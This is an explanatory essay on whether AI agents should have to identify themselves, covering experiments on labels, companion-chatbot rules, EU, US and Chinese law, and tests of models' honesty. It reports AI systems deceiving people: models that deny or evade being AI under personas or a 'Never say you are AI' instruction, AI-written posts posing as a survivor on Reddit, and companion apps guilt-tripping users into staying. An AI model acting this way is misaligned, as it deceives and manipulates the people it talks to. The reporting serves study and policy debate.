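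The university's ethics committee had approved the project and later issued a formal warning. According to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, the team argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators asked the team to apologize publicly and not publish the results, and the team decided not to publish.

The case of the invented survivor shows that labels can protect people in a way the experiments with policy messages couldn't detect. The quality of a statistical argument doesn't depend on who presents it, but an argument that begins "this happened to me" relies on the writer having had the experience, and a reader who learns that an AI wrote it learns that the writer didn't. Gallegos and colleagues used messages full of evidence, and they expect a label to reduce persuasion more when a message sounds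 more human. It would be worth testing this with personal stories, because labels may protect people from false testimony even if they do nothing about ordinary arguments.

### When less influence does harm

Reducing an AI's influence through disclosure doesn't necessarily make people better off. In the COVID-19 experiment, the AI tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, and participants who knew it was an AI kept more of their false belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings likewise left people more attached to views that most economists reject. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning.

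Those warnings also can't all have been accurate. Democrats and Republicans each read that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party's sources, although everyone was talking to the same model. Both groups became harder to persuade, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between them. It is apparently quite easy to make people guarded about a chatbot without giving them a good reason. A campaign could use the same kind of warning to try to get voters to ignore accurate information.

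People need to become more sceptical of bad information than of good, and there is evidence that an AI label doesn't achieve this. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. An AI label lowered their belief in the headlines and their willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. If most of the headlines in someone's feed are true, a label that makes that person doubt all of them equally may do more harm than good.

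Intent disclosure is more promising because it concerns the particular agent. Someone who learns that a chatbot has instructions to promote one side has a reason to look for what it leaves out. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether the longer card reduced the effect of misleading arguments more than that of sound ones. People who read it may have discounted everything the bot said. They also judged the campaign more harshly and wanted stronger penalties against it, which could deter a health authority with an honest message. Intent disclosure also depends on companies reporting their instructions truthfully, as with the AI experts in Erlei's markets.

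### Comfort from a machine

People seeking emotional support usually want to be influenced, because they hope to feel better. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a supportive message from the effect of who people thought had written it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the two effects cancelled out when people knew who had written the message, so they felt about as well understood by an AI as by a human.

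Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply, always written by an AI. When the reply was labeled as human-written, they found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it.

The label probably has a modest effect, judging by a similar experiment with answers to medical questions. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as less empathic when they thought an AI had written it, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). At that size, if one person rates the "human" version and another rates the "AI" version, the "human" version gets the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the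 label had no effect. People rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI just as low on empathy as advice labelled as the AI's alone.

The same words can comfort someone less because of who wrote them. A kind message from a friend may help a person see a problem differently, and it is also a sign that the friend spent time on them and cares how they are. An AI can supply the words, but if people believe that it doesn't care and that writing the message took no effort, they no longer see the message as a sign of care once they see the label.

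Several findings fit this explanation. The drop in Rubin and colleagues' studies came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring, which depend most on somebody being there. In the medical experiment, the label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some of Rubin and colleagues' participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot immediately. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants preferred a human when they could choose, even though they rated the AI's replies higher.

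If this is right, the lower rating needn't be a mistake. Someone who is comforted by the belief that a stranger cared, when no stranger was involved, has been misled, even if the comfort was real. The label corrects that person's false belief but makes them feel worse. Others may needlessly lose something by dismissing useful words because an AI produced them. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the recipient's attitude can't settle what empathy is worth, and compares people who devalue AI to people who miss out on helpful therapy because they distrust psychologists. The comparison works better for advice than for caring, since a psychologist can actually care about a patient.

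Keeping quiet about AI doesn't fully avoid the loss. Rubin and colleagues found that when participants suspected, without being told, that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they felt it was less empathic and less supportive. As more people use AI to write their messages, this suspicion could spread to messages that a friend wrote alone. A labelling rule that people trusted might therefore protect the value of human messages, because readers could assume that an unlabelled message was written without AI.

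### Confiding in a machine

Knowing that the other party is an AI can also make people less guarded. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this with an on-screen interviewer that asked people about matters such as how well they slept. They told half of the participants that the interviewer was fully automatic, and the other half that a colleague in another room was operating it and could see and hear them. Whichever they were told, a human actually operated it in some interviews and software ran it in others.

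People who thought the interviewer was automatic reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 points on the questionnaire) and made less effort to present themselves well (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a human was actually in control made no detectable difference to either score. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The difference in self-presentation was only just significant. The analysis excluded at least 64 of the 239 people recruited because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer, so the results cover only people who believed what they had been told.

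This version of the study measured how people felt about opening up, not what they revealed. Lucas and colleagues published a fuller account in *Computers in Human Behavior* the same year. According to USC Today's summary, people were more honest about their symptoms, even embarrassing ones, when they believed no human was observing.

That seems to conflict with the coin-toss experiments, in which people lied more to a machine. Both results make sense if people care less about how they look to a machine. They would then have less reason to hide an embarrassing truth, such as a drinking problem, and less reason to avoid a profitable lie, such as claiming a few extra heads.

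Later research doesn't all agree. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues in which each participant chatted with two identical bots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam and found those chats more comforting. But the study had only 22 participants, and most of them suspected that Sam was a bot too. They also used more emotional language with D12, so it isn't clear that they told Sam more about their feelings. The questions were about everyday subjects such as work and social life, where fear of judgement matters less than it does in a mental health interview.

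The benefit of an automatic interviewer may fade with repeated use. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which patients who repeatedly talked to a virtual human became more concerned with making a good impression. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt better after confiding in a partner for 25 minutes, whether they believed the partner was a human or an AI. The label may affect how readily people start talking more than how much talking helps them.

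The 2014 result has another limit when applied to today's chatbots. The study compared an automatic interviewer with a stranger watching from the next room, so participants may have been reacting to the stranger. A company may store conversations with a chatbot that is labeled as AI, so a human could still see them. People who assume that talking to an AI is private could reveal more than they would if they knew where their words went.

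In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), several users of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, said that a chatbot's friendliness or casual tone had led them to share more than they normally would. Many opened up gradually as the chatbot came to seem more human, even though they knew it was an AI. Several worried more about the company behind the chatbot losing their data than about it collecting too much. The label "AI" gave these users no information about the risk they were taking, which came from that company.

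### Reminding people who already know

Some lawmakers want companion chatbots to keep repeating that they aren't human. A New York bill, for example, required a reminder at least every three hours, according to The State News (2026). The people who use these apps have normally chosen to talk to an AI, so a reminder would have to protect them by bringing back to mind something they have stopped thinking about, rather than by correcting a mistaken belief.

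The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users a chatbot isn't human would keep them from getting attached to it. In a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding then leads to attachment. On this account, a reminder repeats what made the user feel safe enough to confide. The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that remembering that a chatbot isn't human would prevent attachment.

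University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* also warns that people who turn to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel worse when reminded that their companion isn't a person. In the most extreme cases, the two researchers write, reminders might contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this on the last message of a young person who had wanted to join a chatbot in its own world. That message shows how serious the danger is for some users, but not that a reminder caused or worsened it. The commentary draws on related research, and the researchers haven't tested reminders on companion users.

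*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a similar worry. If people already doubt that an AI can be much of a companion, constantly reminding them that it is an AI may change little, and could deprive some users of companionship that does them good by reinforcing that doubt.

The experiments already described partly support both concerns. The persuasive chatbot's banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation and had no measurable effect, which suggests that repeating a known fact may do nothing. But in De Cicco and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a bot less when it mentioned during the chat that it was a bot, even if they already knew. People also valued the supportive replies less when they thought an AI had written them, though companion users have presumably accepted that loss from the start. None of these participants had spent months talking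 to the same chatbot every evening, so a lonely regular user may react differently.

It is also uncertain how much harm reminders could prevent. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on users' loneliness or relationships in that study, and that four weeks after it ended the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people who saw Replika as more human reported that it had affected their dealings with other people more. Reminders that made it seem less human might therefore weaken both its good and bad effects, though this is a guess based on a correlation. The average effect on people assigned to use an app is also weak evidence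 about the minority who choose to use one and become dependent on it.

Supporters of reminders reasonably reply that the usual notice is badly designed. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* proposes replacing one-time notices with regular ones that explain a chatbot's limits, its risks to mental health and the signs that a user is becoming dependent. An opinion article in Undark (2025) also calls for frequent reminders, but as one measure among several. It says that when a user shows signs of despair or psychosis, the chatbot should stop going along with delusions and direct the person to human help.

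This answers part of the objection, because such notices would give users information they may not have. The difference is clearest for someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and loves them. That person would readily agree that it is an AI, so a reminder of that wouldn't correct the dangerous belief. A statement about what the chatbot can't do at least addresses it, though a person with a delusion may not accept the correction, and the lonely user might find it just as painful. MSUToday (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also want researchers to find the best wording and to measure how reminders affect dependence. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to require reminders before that research is done.

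Some of the pressure on users comes from how companies design these apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as ones that made users feel guilty for leaving, and these messages significantly increased how long people stayed. A user who knows the companion is software can still feel bad about leaving.

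## What the law requires and whether agents comply

Researchers haven't settled when labels help, but some laws already require them. As of December 2026, most AI systems that talk to people in the European Union must disclose that they are AI, and China and several US states have similar rules for companion chatbots.

### The European duty

The broadest of these duties is in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It is a form of mandatory identification, a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The duty falls on providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. They must build any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn it is an AI no later than the first interaction. If a hotel only uses another company's finished booking agent,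 the duty falls on the supplier, not the hotel.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out what the Commission expects, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A chatbot can state in its opening message that it is an AI, and a phone agent can say so at the start of the call. A notice buried in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or the word "assistant" isn't enough. The Commission also rejects ambiguous signals, so the bot in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which went on to call itself the dispatcher, might fail this standard.

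One clear notice is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders where it sees more risk, for example when a chatbot gives financial advice or when users may become attached to it, though there is little evidence yet that reminders work. In every setting, an agent must say that it is an AI when someone asks or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this.

A provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and wants "almost no doubt left". It allows the exception for a coding tool sold only to professional developers, or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot open to the general public will rarely qualify, because its users may include children or people who know little about AI. Popular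 chatbots therefore need a label, even though nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew that they were talking to an AI.

Article 50 also has an exception for criminal investigations, so the police can use an undercover AI agent if the law authorises it. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself. The Act does not cover systems built and used only for scientific research, so Article 50 might not apply to an experiment like the secret one on Reddit, though it would still have to meet research-ethics standards.

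Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to IT之家's *欧盟AI新规来了，聊天机器人必须亮明身份* (2026), a Chinese report on the new rules.

### California, other US states and China

California passed its first bot law a few months after the Duplex demonstration, and it took effect in July 2019. It is much narrower than Article 50. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity with the aim of deceiving them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Owners who disclose that their bot is a bot are not liable. Anyone bringing a case has to prove intent, which is hard. According to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, the law also gives the people deceived no right to sue under it. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August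 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. An app that is plainly an AI may therefore not have to notify adults, although in Europe it probably would. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI even when that is obvious, and repeat the notice at least every three hours. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

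In September 2026 California's governor signed another law, known as Adam's Law, which will change the rules for minors. Operators will have to determine each user's age or protect everyone as if they were children (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also give periodic notices during long conversations with children, and take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion (GovBuddy 2026, *SB 1119*). Restricting these claims addresses more directly than an AI label the dangerous belief that a chatbot loves its user. However, the old three-hour reminders lapse on 1 January 2027 and the new notices begin on 1 July, which appears to leave a six-month gap.

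Twelve states have passed companion-chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear disclosure, but only some require operators to repeat it. Washington's law is the strictest on lying, because it requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

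Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that China's rules for companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must tell every user directly that they are talking to an AI, according to Just Security, and must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers also can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative. The rules go well beyond labelling, since they also restrict emotional manipulation by the chatbot.

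| Law | Trigger | Timing and repetition | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | AI interacts directly with a person | By the first interaction; reminders in riskier settings | Obvious AI, criminal investigations | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, 2019 | Bot used online to deceive someone about a sale or vote | No set time or repetition | Bots whose owners disclose them | No private lawsuits under the law itself |
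| California, SB 243 | Companion that people could mistake for a human, or a user known to be a minor | Every three hours for known minors | Customer-service bots, some game bots and voice assistants | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Other state companion laws | Continuing conversation with a chatbot | Some at the start, some repeatedly | Business bots, except in Hawaii | Varies |
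| China | Companion service offered to the public | Every user told; break reminder after two hours | None based on the user's age | Providers liable |

### An agent that phones a restaurant

Suppose someone in Paris asks an AI agent to book a table by phone. The guidelines explicitly cover agents that make bookings, so the agent must tell the restaurant worker that it is an AI. If a provider doesn't know in advance whether its agent will contact a person or another machine, it must design the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. The customer, who is acting privately, has no duty under this paragraph of the law.

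The Commission also expects the agent to disclose whom it is acting for. This could matter more to the customer than the AI label does, because von Schenk and colleagues found that people were more generous to a machine when they knew a human would get its money. But Article 50 itself mentions only that people are interacting with an AI, so a court might decide that the Commission has added a requirement that isn't in the Act. Naming the customer is also not the same as intent disclosure, since the restaurant still doesn't learn the agent's instructions.

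California's 2019 law and SB 243 don't seem to require a booking agent to disclose that it is an AI on an ordinary phone call. The 2019 law applies only to websites and digital applications, and SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots. Google's spoken announcement goes further than these two laws require.

### An agent that shops under its user's login

An agent that buys shoes on a website usually deals with the seller's computers rather than a person. The European guidelines exclude exchanges between machines when the output isn't meant to reach anyone. The agent would have to identify itself if it wrote to a human seller with a question. At important moments, such as authorising a payment, it should also remind its own user that it is an AI. But the website's owner has no right under Article 50 to know that the shopper is software.

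Websites can try to create such a right through their own terms. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can do this with a user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its shopping assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). With such a label, users would have lost the agent's help.

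Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. It argued that users could let the assistant into their accounts but couldn't authorise it on Amazon's behalf. In March 2026 a district court agreed that Amazon was likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 4 August, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

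The appeals court reasoned that the users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog. EFF, a digital-rights group, had made a similar argument to the court and welcomed the ruling.

Amazon lost the injunction, but its lawsuit continues in the lower court. The judges held that hiding what its agent was probably didn't make Perplexity a hacker. They didn't hold that agents may hide what they are, and the law firm ZwillGen points out that they didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation. ZwillGen also thinks an agent's degree of autonomy may matter in future cases. The Comet assistant needed a user's direction, so a company whose agent shops largely on its own can't rely on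 getting the same ruling.

### A person who sends AI-written messages

The third case is someone who asks a chatbot to write a charming reply to a date, then reads it and sends it. Article 50(1) doesn't apply, because the date is talking to a person who used a tool. The guidelines treat customer-service workers who write with AI help the same way, if they properly review the text and still hold the conversation themselves. A company can't avoid the duty just by giving a worker the chance to step in.

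Another part of Article 50 requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, with an exception for routine editing. A date who received such text would see the mark only if a program looked for it. Article 50 also requires visible labels on some published text about matters of public interest, but not on love letters. In California, a person's own account counts as a bot only if software is responsible for nearly everything it does.

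If the person instead lets an agent read and answer messages by itself, the date is interacting directly with an AI, and the agent's provider must make the agent disclose this. But the date can't tell whether someone read a message before it was sent, and a regulator would need records from the sender's device or the AI company to find out.

### Whether models admit it when asked

A company can easily meet the basic duty to disclose by playing a fixed announcement before the language model generates any text. Guaranteeing a truthful answer later in the conversation is harder, because the model generates the reply. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models answer truthfully, using questions from 784 people in 49 countries. The participants read or heard the start of a conversation, for example with a bank's customer service, and wrote or spoke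 what they would say to find out whether the other party was human.

The researchers then gave 17 text models and six speech models a role in a similar conversation and asked them the most direct questions. The instructions didn't mention disclosure. Depending on the model, text models clearly disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of their answers, and speech models in 10% to 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed most often, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in 86% of answers and its older GPT-4o in only 13%. The researchers counted evasive replies, as well as lies, as failures to disclose. Newer models may behave differently.

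The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, which makes compliance hard to check. If a regulator asked the best model ten different questions, and it had an independent 92% chance of answering each one clearly, it would fail at least one 57% of the time. A regulator who asked only one question could easily pass a much worse model.

People often don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. Only 31% of the participants' questions were direct ones like "Are you a bot?" Others asked whether the speaker was married or could join a video call. People were especially reluctant to be blunt in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence. The Commission wants an agent to say it is an AI whenever someone seems confused, so a system that recognises only the direct question won't fully comply.

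A single instruction can sharply reduce how often a model discloses that it is an AI. For the three best models in each medium, *RealityTest* found disclosure rates of 75–91% with no role, 52–78% with a role, and 3–27% when the instructions included "Never say you are AI." Claude Opus 4.6 went from nearly 90% without a role to under 5% with that instruction. Yet under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The model may sometimes have dodged the question rather than lied, but even then a person who wanted to know would not have got an answer.

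*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each of them five questions, 20 times per question. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, all now old. None of the 300 answers admitted to being AI, even after the statement that using AI to deceive people is unethical.

Giving a model a professional role can make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI, even without an instruction to hide it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 models that anyone can download and run. They disclosed that they were AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions but in only 36% when playing a professional. On the first question, they disclosed 35% of the time as a financial adviser and 4% as a neurosurgeon. The questions were about the speaker's expertise, so many of these failures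 were omissions rather than denials, but they could still mislead someone deciding whether to trust medical advice.

In the same study, adding the instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 23% to 67%, whereas a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26%. A company can therefore get its agent to disclose much more often by adding one specific sentence, but not often enough to satisfy a rule that allows no exceptions.

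In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make chatbots disclose that they are AI when asked directly. Developers could train the model to do this or add a classifier, a smaller program that detects the question and corrects the reply. The chatbot could still play a character. It could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which concerns its role, but not to "Are you a human?"

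European law doesn't require the companies that make the underlying models to ensure disclosure. Article 50 applies to finished systems, and the Commission only encourages model makers to help. A firm that builds a phone agent and tells it to pose as a human breaks the rule, but the company that sold the firm a model that follows that instruction has not necessarily broken it.

### Whether people can tell unaided

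Whether an agent tells the truth about being an AI matters more because people mostly can't recognise one by themselves. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then said which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, which is worse than chance.

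AI-generated voices are also hard to recognise. *RealityTest* cites a study in which listeners identified them only 60% of the time. Experience with the subject doesn't seem to help much, since Gausen and colleagues describe research in which seasoned academic reviewers struggled to distinguish ChatGPT's abstracts from human ones.

Participants in these tests had one advantage in spotting an AI, because they knew that one might be involved. The forum users who argued with the Zurich team's bots had no such warning. But someone who talks to the same partner for a week, as in the romance-scam study, has more evidence to go on than a judge with five minutes.

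People often suspect that they are dealing with an AI, but the suspicion is often mistaken, as it was in Jiang and colleagues' all-human groups. In *RealityTest*'s survey of 503 people in the UK, 63% remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

### Proving what an agent is

A user-agent string doesn't prove which agent sent a request, because any program can send any name. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The company behind the agent creates two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret while publishing the other. The agent uses the secret key to compute a signature for each request. The website checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if someone without the secret key made the signature or altered the request. With signatures, Amazon could be sure that a request sent in the name of Perplexity's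 assistant really came from it.

Signatures can also carry information about the person an agent acts for. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, apps that hold officially verified documents, could store proof of an agent's identity and of what its user has authorised it to do. A restaurant could then check that a caller represents the named customer. It would need equipment to do this, since a person can't verify a signature by ear, and few restaurants have that equipment.

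Watermarks and signed metadata show where a picture, recording or text came from, if they survive compression and copying and the recipient has a tool to read them. But Gausen and colleagues point out that these methods can't reliably tell someone in the middle of a conversation what they are talking to.

None of these methods identifies an agent whose operator doesn't want it identified. A valid signature shows that a caller is a particular company's agent, but a caller without one could still be an AI. A fraudster can download a model, run it on a private computer, tell it to deny being an AI and remove any marks. Article 50 applies to foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU, but a regulator has to identify those providers before it can fine them.

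The alternative is to have humans prove that they are human. An organisation would check once, perhaps with a passport or an iris scan, that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and then place a credential on their phone. The phone can use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. According to Eichen and Leong, California's draft rules on age checks would allow similar cryptographic methods, which confirm whether a user is a minor and reveal nothing else.

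A credential like this would make it hard to run thousands of fake people, because a real person would have to enrol for each one. But it wouldn't show who typed a particular message. The owner could hand the phone to an agent or sell the credential to a scammer, and the proof would still be valid.

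## Whether identification should be mandatory

Requiring AI agents to be identified as AI could be worthwhile even though fraudsters will evade the rule, because many agents belong to companies that regulators can find and penalize. The rule could also do harm even if everyone obeyed it. Judging its overall effect requires knowing who ends up better or worse off, but most of the experiments measured other things, such as sales and cooperation rates.

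### Whose gains and losses count

Welfare here means the combined well-being of all the people an interaction affects, including the person who talks to the agent, the agent's principal, and outsiders such as a rival seller. Points an AI earns in a game count only if they go to a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues similarly write that discrimination against machines, unlike discrimination against human groups, is not a serious problem. Anyone who thinks AI systems have interests of their own would have to include those too.

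By this measure, some of the lost cooperation in the laboratory did people no harm. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, a second player who exploited the AI took 100 points instead of 70. Nobody collected the AI's points, so the player gained 30 and no other participant lost anything. If a person had been collecting them, exploitation would have reduced the two people's combined total from 140 points to 100.

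A lost sale is just as ambiguous. Suppose a bot calls to offer a loan that would earn the lender €30, and the customer hangs up on hearing that the caller is an AI. The table uses invented numbers to show how the lost sale affects each party.

| The loan the customer turned down | Customer | Lender | Rival lender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth €40 to the customer, with no alternative | −€40 | −€30 | €0 | −€70 |
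| No better than a rival's loan, which the customer takes instead | €0 | −€30 | +€30 | €0 |
| A bad deal that would have cost the customer €50 | +€50 | −€30 | €0 | +€20 |

The fall of almost 80% in loan sales that Luo and colleagues found could reflect any mixture of these three. To find out the mixture, researchers would have to compare the finances of customers who were told the agent was an AI with those of customers who weren't, perhaps a year later.

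When a receptionist hangs up on a booking agent, most of the loss may likewise fall on people who weren't on the phone. The receptionist saves a minute, but the customer loses the haircut or has to ring again, and the salon loses the booking unless someone else takes the slot. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, the label mostly moved money from players called "AI" to players called "Human". Such a transfer doesn't change the total, but it can still be unfair if the same people lose every time.

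### The case for a duty

In 1865 the British Parliament required someone with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposed an equivalent for AI. Designers would have to make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of every interaction, even with another AI. Walsh points out that someone who sends a bot to haggle over a car would want the bot to be told whether it is dealing with a person or the dealer's software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people" altogether. He argued in a 2023 essay that they would destroy trust and that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed (Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the main passages). More recently, the AI critic Gary Marcus repeated Dennett's call in *We URGENTLY need a federal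 law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

These proposals rest on the idea of a right to know, which has two premises. The first is that people choose differently depending on whether the other party is human, and the experiments on cooperation, bargaining and comfort support it. The second is that someone who knows such a fact shouldn't profit from another person's ignorance of it. This seems too broad, because people routinely hide relevant facts about how they work. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* notes that the law has never required producers to disclose exactly how they create a work, and that nobody can sue over an undisclosed ghostwriter.

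The same article argues that AI is different, because consumers strongly prefer human work and regard silence about AI as deceptive. This argument is more convincing for agents than for books, because people in a conversation give something back, such as patience, sympathy or a secret, and may do so only because they think they are talking to a person. Still, it could justify a right to find out whether an agent is an AI rather than a right to be told without asking. The AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, quoted in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, thinks people should have the option to know, but says of a simple call to customer service, "I just want to get my answer."

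The argument that mandatory identification protects people from fraud needs more premises. Concealment has to make fraud easier, the label has to put victims on their guard, and fraudsters have to use the label. Most criminals won't, so the argument works better for organizations that fall between honest businesses and criminals, such as a lender with harsh terms or a campaign that invents supporters. These organizations can obey a rule, and they have assets a regulator can seize. A duty to identify AI agents also lets the regulator act against concealment without proving that a particular victim lost money.

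Developers could also make things harder for criminals by training models to admit to being AI. Gausen and colleagues argue that a scammer would then have to risk the victim asking or spend effort suppressing the answer. At the moment, a single instruction is usually enough to suppress it. The six older text models they tested still disclosed less than 25% of the time, even with a second instruction to always disclose when asked.

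A third argument concerns accountability. An injured person can't hold anyone responsible for an agent without knowing who runs it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law must be able to tie every action by an AI to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules make banks tie transactions to identifiable people. This is mostly an argument for naming the principal, since the label "AI" gives no name and humans can also be hard to trace. But people who know that a go-between is a machine at least know not to rely on it to refuse dishonest instructions, as a human might. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which delegating to AI made dishonesty easier, because the AI might carry out instructions that a human would reject.

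The best reason for making identification compulsory gets less attention, which is that labels help people learn what AI agents are like. Without labels, Jiang and colleagues' selectors credited humans with some of the bots' generosity. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found something similar with pictures, where the works people liked tended to be the ones they credited to humans, whatever the real source. If this also happens with agents, a helpful unlabelled agent improves the reputation of people, while AI gets its reputation from the clumsy agents that everyone recognises. A company that labels a good agent helps to correct this, but it bears all the disadvantages of the label while other companies share the benefit. Each company would therefore prefer to leave its own agent unlabelled and rely on the others to label theirs.

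Mandatory identification may teach people little if the label says only "AI", because the category is so broad. A more detailed label would help. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposes that an agent should produce a cryptographic token containing a product identifier and, if the agent learns from its surroundings, a record of its ownership and training. People's own software could then track each product separately.

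### The case against

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues warn that a ten-point drop in cooperation could add up to a large loss if many people deal with a bot every day. But cooperation with labelled agents reached human levels when the agents behaved well and could talk, though it might have been even higher without the label. Requiring agents to identify themselves as AI therefore probably reduces cooperation somewhat, but nobody knows by how much for the agents people use today.

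The loss is easier to see when an agent speaks for someone, as in the bargaining game, where delegates thought to be AI earned less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. Some of the people who lose out may have few alternatives to using an agent, such as those who stammer or don't speak the local language. One counterargument is that a hidden delegate gains at the expense of someone who didn't know the facts. That's a good argument if the facts matter to the deal, for instance because nobody can tell whether the agent has the authority to make it. But it doesn't justify charging customers more for the same goods just because software spoke for them.

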